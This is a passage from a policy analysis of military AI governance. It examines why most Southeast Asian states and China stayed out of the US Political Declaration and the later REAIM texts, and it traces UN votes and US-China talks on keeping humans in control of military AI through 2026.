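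### Why most of Southeast Asia stayed outside the Declaration

Singapore was the only ASEAN member in the November 2023 group. None of the other ASEAN governments appears to have said publicly why it did not join, so accounts of their motives are inferences.

Analysts mention the nuclear clause more than any other obstacle to endorsement. Palayer and Bruun repeat Depp's account of why it deterred some states. Southeast Asian governments could well have had the same objection, since they have their own treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region. But in November 2023, after the clause had been removed, Singapore was the only one of them that endorsed the declaration. The clause may explain their hesitation in early 2023, but it cannot explain why the others still did not endorse the text in November.

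Malaysia's choices best fit the idea that governments wanted to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. Malaysia endorsed the Call to Action, which both powers supported, but was not among the first states to endorse the US Political Declaration. The idea fits Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam less well. They were not in that first group either, but they also did not endorse the Call to Action, even though doing so would have offended neither power.

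Some governments prefer a treaty, most clearly the Philippines. In May 2023 it was one of 14 sponsors of a draft protocol on autonomous weapons, which would add binding rules to the UN convention on conventional weapons. It hosted a regional conference on these weapons the same year and co-sponsored the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on them. Thailand, an observer at the convention, endorsed the September 2025 statement in favour of moving towards negotiations, though it left open whether the result should be binding.

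Governments that want a treaty can still support the Declaration. Panama sponsored the same draft protocol as the Philippines but endorsed the Declaration. Austria, which leads the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, helps chair one of the Declaration's working groups. The Philippines later endorsed the voluntary A Coruña text, so its objection to the Declaration cannot have been simply that it is voluntary.

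Another possible motive for Southeast Asian governments is the related concern that too many separate initiatives weaken the UN. The secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI recorded the view that efforts outside the UN, though useful, risked fragmenting the debate and undermining more inclusive talks, but Bruun and colleagues do not say which governments held this view.

Much of the explanation may be that many defence ministries had no settled position on the subject. When the secretary-general asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, submissions came in on behalf of 73 states. A year later, only 31 states answered a similar request about other military uses of AI. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them.

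Endorsing the Declaration also creates work for a defence ministry. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from Singapore's RSIS, argued that even the Blueprint would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it. A ministry with few AI specialists would have good reason to wait.

### The ASEAN defence ministers' statement

Southeast Asian defence ministers met in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025 and adopted a joint statement on AI in defence. The statement (ASEAN, 2025) mentions neither the Declaration nor REAIM. The documents it notes include the UN's Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in 2024, and that year's UN General Assembly resolution on military AI.

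The ASEAN ministers went further on responsibility than the US Declaration does. They committed to ensuring that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines", a flat prohibition that closely follows a principle the UN expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019. The Declaration, in the copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that military use of AI should be accountable and take place "within a responsible human chain of command and control", which armies already have.

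The ministers also recognised a need for safeguards, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". This is closer to the Blueprint than to the Declaration, but it comes in the opening section of the ASEAN statement, before the ministers' commitments.

ASEAN's text has no counterpart to the Declaration's measures on legal review, senior oversight, auditing, testing and shutdown, so a navy buying a ship-tracking tool could not use it to write a test plan. The ministers listed "overdependence" among the risks, which resembles the automation bias described in the Declaration, but they did not call for training users to avoid it.

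The ministers gave much more attention to the gap in AI capability among ASEAN's own members. They promised to narrow it through training, joint research, shared lessons and "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". The Jakarta journalist had raised this gap with Dean nine months earlier, and the work on the Declaration did not address it.

The ministers assigned the follow-up to existing bodies, including ASEAN's cyber defence network and a cybersecurity centre. They also encouraged their joint working groups with eight outside powers to take up AI. The United States and China both belong to those groups, so a Southeast Asian government can discuss military AI with both there without endorsing either country's text.

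## Why did China endorse only the first REAIM text?

China does not appear to have explained publicly why it endorsed the Call to Action but none of the later texts. Its officials presented their principles at the Seoul and A Coruña summits without saying why they would not sign, so the reasons have to be inferred from what China endorsed, what it declined and how it voted at the UN. Most likely, China endorsed the Call to Action because it required very little of its endorsers, and declined the later texts because it wants anything more specific to come from talks in which it can block or change the wording.

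### What China did at each summit

China endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023 but has never endorsed the Political Declaration, which the United States launched at the same summit. China is not on the State Department's November 2023 list of supporters, and Wang, covering the announcement for the South China Morning Post, called China "notably absent". Anyone who lists China among the Declaration's supporters has probably confused the two texts.

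In September 2024 Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led a delegation to Seoul. China took part but did not back the Blueprint, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). The Communist Party newspaper Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" this. It quoted Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who listed the principles the delegation had presented and said other parties had received them well. Neither she nor Ma gave a reason for not backing the Blueprint.

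Li Chijiang, another deputy head of the department, led the delegation to A Coruña in February 2026, where China again did not endorse the text. The ministry's account of his remarks, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, doesn't explain the decision either.

### China's stated position

China's position has changed little since 2021, when it submitted a paper on military AI to a review conference of the UN convention on conventional weapons. Li Song, China's arms control ambassador, said there that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons. According to the South China Morning Post, he also opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". In its proposed Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing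 and using military AI.

A fuller statement is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN secretary-general's report on the subject. It has five principles:

- Countries should be prudent, and major ones should not seek absolute military advantage through AI.
- Humans should always bear final responsibility, and "relevant weapon systems" must stay under human control.
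- Military AI should help to keep the peace, comply with humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties.
- Governments should assess risks early and train personnel without holding back innovation.
- The UN should play its "due role", and rules should rest on broad participation and extensive consensus.

Much of the Chinese submission overlaps with the Declaration. Under both, states should follow humanitarian law and train their people, and the submission also proposes a testing system graded by risk. The Chinese wording on human control is stronger, since the Declaration calls only for a responsible human chain of command. But the submission does not define which weapon systems are "relevant" or what a person must do to control one, which leaves each government about as much room for interpretation as the American phrase "high-consequence".

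The first principle has no counterpart in the Declaration's ten measures. It is presumably directed at the United States, which has the most to give up if major powers stop seeking an advantage. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, made a related complaint about technology blockades at the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue, where Haugh promoted the Declaration. He probably meant American limits on selling advanced chips to China. A government with that complaint would want rules on military AI to cover access to the technology as well as its use.

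At A Coruña, Li called this approach "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and urged countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He said China would continue building AI into its armed forces, but would avoid an arms race and keep its policy transparent. A month later, the defence ministry used the same principle against the United States. Asked about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI, ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin replied that humans must keep control of all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

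### Did China object to American authorship?

This would explain why China stayed out of the Declaration, which it could join only by supporting an American text signed mostly by American allies. It might also have made the Blueprint less attractive to China, because one of its points acknowledges the Declaration by name.

Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily whose analysis Geopolitechs summarised, partly agrees with this view. He argues that the United States prefers to make rules in a "small circle" of allies, and that China fears the existing framework would entrench Western technological dominance. These are a journalist's reasons, not the government's, but Beijing Daily is a party newspaper, so they are unlikely to differ much from official thinking.

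American authorship explains much less about China's response to the REAIM texts, which other governments sponsored. China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. Both also refused the A Coruña text, so China's refusal was hardly a stand against Washington.

### The preference for the United Nations

China's votes support its claim to prefer the UN. When the General Assembly adopted its second resolution on military AI on 1 December 2025, 167 states, including China, voted for it. Five, including Russia and the United States, voted against, and five abstained, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

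The resolution came from REAIM's founders, so China supported their work inside the UN but, two months later, declined to endorse the text of their summit series. This contrast is the best evidence that the forum matters to China, but it does not isolate the effect of the forum, because the resolution also asked much less of governments than the A Coruña text did. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the resolution provided only for the talks in Geneva and a factual summary afterwards.

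At the Geneva exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026, Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, said the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend. He wanted a consensus-based framework with universal participation and said weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Just Security reports that China supported a new UN process on military AI, as most states there did, and that it accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies.

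The United States did not attend. When the resolution was adopted, it had argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN was a gross violation of national sovereignty. By June 2026 it had also suspended its work on the Political Declaration, so it was promoting neither a UN process nor its own alternative. Russia did attend. It called REAIM "destructive", and its representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures", according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The participants reached no consensus on what to do, though they largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

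The main evidence against the UN explanation is that China endorsed the Call to Action, which came from outside the UN. REAIM also did not become less inclusive afterwards in a way that might have changed China's mind. The organisers left Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine, but they had already done so in 2023.

China may also prefer the UN partly because it could have a veto there. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, but the expert group on autonomous weapons and some other UN bodies work by consensus. China's submission and Shen's statement both call for consensus. If a new UN process adopted that rule, China could take part and still block any outcome it disliked. At REAIM, the hosts can publish a text without China's agreement, and China can only endorse it or stay out.

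China will probably face that choice again, because Kenya announced at the Geneva meeting that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. The announcement settled doubts about whether the series would continue.

### Keeping military options open

The analysts Wang consulted in 2023 thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options. This fits well with what happened at REAIM, where China endorsed the first and vaguest text and declined the next two, which the organisers tried to make more practical. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in Seoul that the first summit had been about "creating shared understanding" and that the second was moving towards action. Giacomo Persi Paoli, of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned at the time that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off.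 He called the Blueprint an incremental step, but about 30 of the governments attending evidently found even that too much.

Secrecy may have mattered as much as freedom of action, since the Declaration's endorsers promise to release some information about what they do. On 6 November 2023, a week before the State Department published its list of endorsers, American and Chinese officials held their first arms control talks in several years. Mallory Stewart, who led the American side, later described a "fundamental disagreement over basic concepts" in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an interview with Kimball and Giacomo (2024). Her government saw transparency as stabilising, but China had not even taken up a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of missile tests, although it had such an arrangement with Russia. Stewart was talking about nuclear weapons, and she was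 not a neutral source. Still, a government that has not agreed to give the United States notice of missile tests is unlikely to welcome questions about its military software. Jin also mentions defence secrets, and says China needs "strategic space" to develop military AI while it catches up.

But endorsing these texts limits a government's options very little. The United States endorsed both the Declaration and the Blueprint. Klare notes that in early 2026 its forces used an AI targeting system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran, and neither text forbids such a system. China could likewise have endorsed the texts and continued its own programmes. It also says publicly that it wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which would restrict it far more than anything REAIM has produced.

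That second objection is weaker than it looks, because supporting a treaty commits China to little while the consensus rule keeps the treaty out of reach. Just Security expects China to be cautious about moving quickly towards anything that would constrain its current advantages. An endorsement of the Blueprint would have taken effect at once, and critics could have quoted it against China the next time its forces showed off an autonomous weapon. China's government dislikes explaining its military programmes, so this may have been reason enough not to endorse the text.

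### Wording and the nuclear clause

The Blueprint's nuclear clause is an obvious suspect, since the Call to Action had none.

Two facts count against this explanation. China stayed out of the Declaration even after the United States removed the nuclear clause. And in November 2024, about two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China had no objection to the basic principle.

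China may still have objected to the Blueprint's version, which is broader. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint calls for human control and involvement in "all actions" critical to informing and carrying out that decision (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Software that analyses radar and satellite data for signs of a missile attack would inform the decision without making it, so the Blueprint's clause would apply to it and the Lima wording might not. According to Stewart, the United States had watched China develop the capacity to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. That leaves very little time to check a warning, and a military in that position might want to automate some of the work. However, no Chinese official seems to have made this argument, and it would not explain why China refused the Declaration.

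The Blueprint's wording on human judgement and control over the use of force is unlikely to be why China did not endorse it, because that wording is milder than what China itself demands for weapon systems.

Jin criticizes the wording for a different reason, saying that principles such as "responsible use" are too vague and that the A Coruña text lacks practical force. But the Call to Action was vaguer still, and Chinese officials use "responsible" in nearly every statement they make on the subject. His other point is more convincing. He says the text had no mechanism to offset the lead of countries that developed the technology first, which matches what Dong said in Singapore and the first of China's five principles. If he is right, China declined to endorse the text partly because it lacked such a mechanism.

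### Talks with the United States in 2026

While declining the A Coruña text and disagreeing about the UN, the two governments also began to discuss AI directly. After the presidents' meeting in Beijing in May, officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled another dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. None of this limits what either military may do with AI, but a working channel could help if, for example, one side's drone strayed towards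 the other's ship without orders.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In his remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

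The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The article presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military use or say that Trump agreed. China has put the same principle in its own papers for years, so Xi made no concession by repeating it. He could also repeat it as one of two equals, without accepting a text that South Korea or Spain had drafted.

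Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, because a commander could approve an operation at the start and leave software to choose every target after that. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained by late November how the agreement would work.
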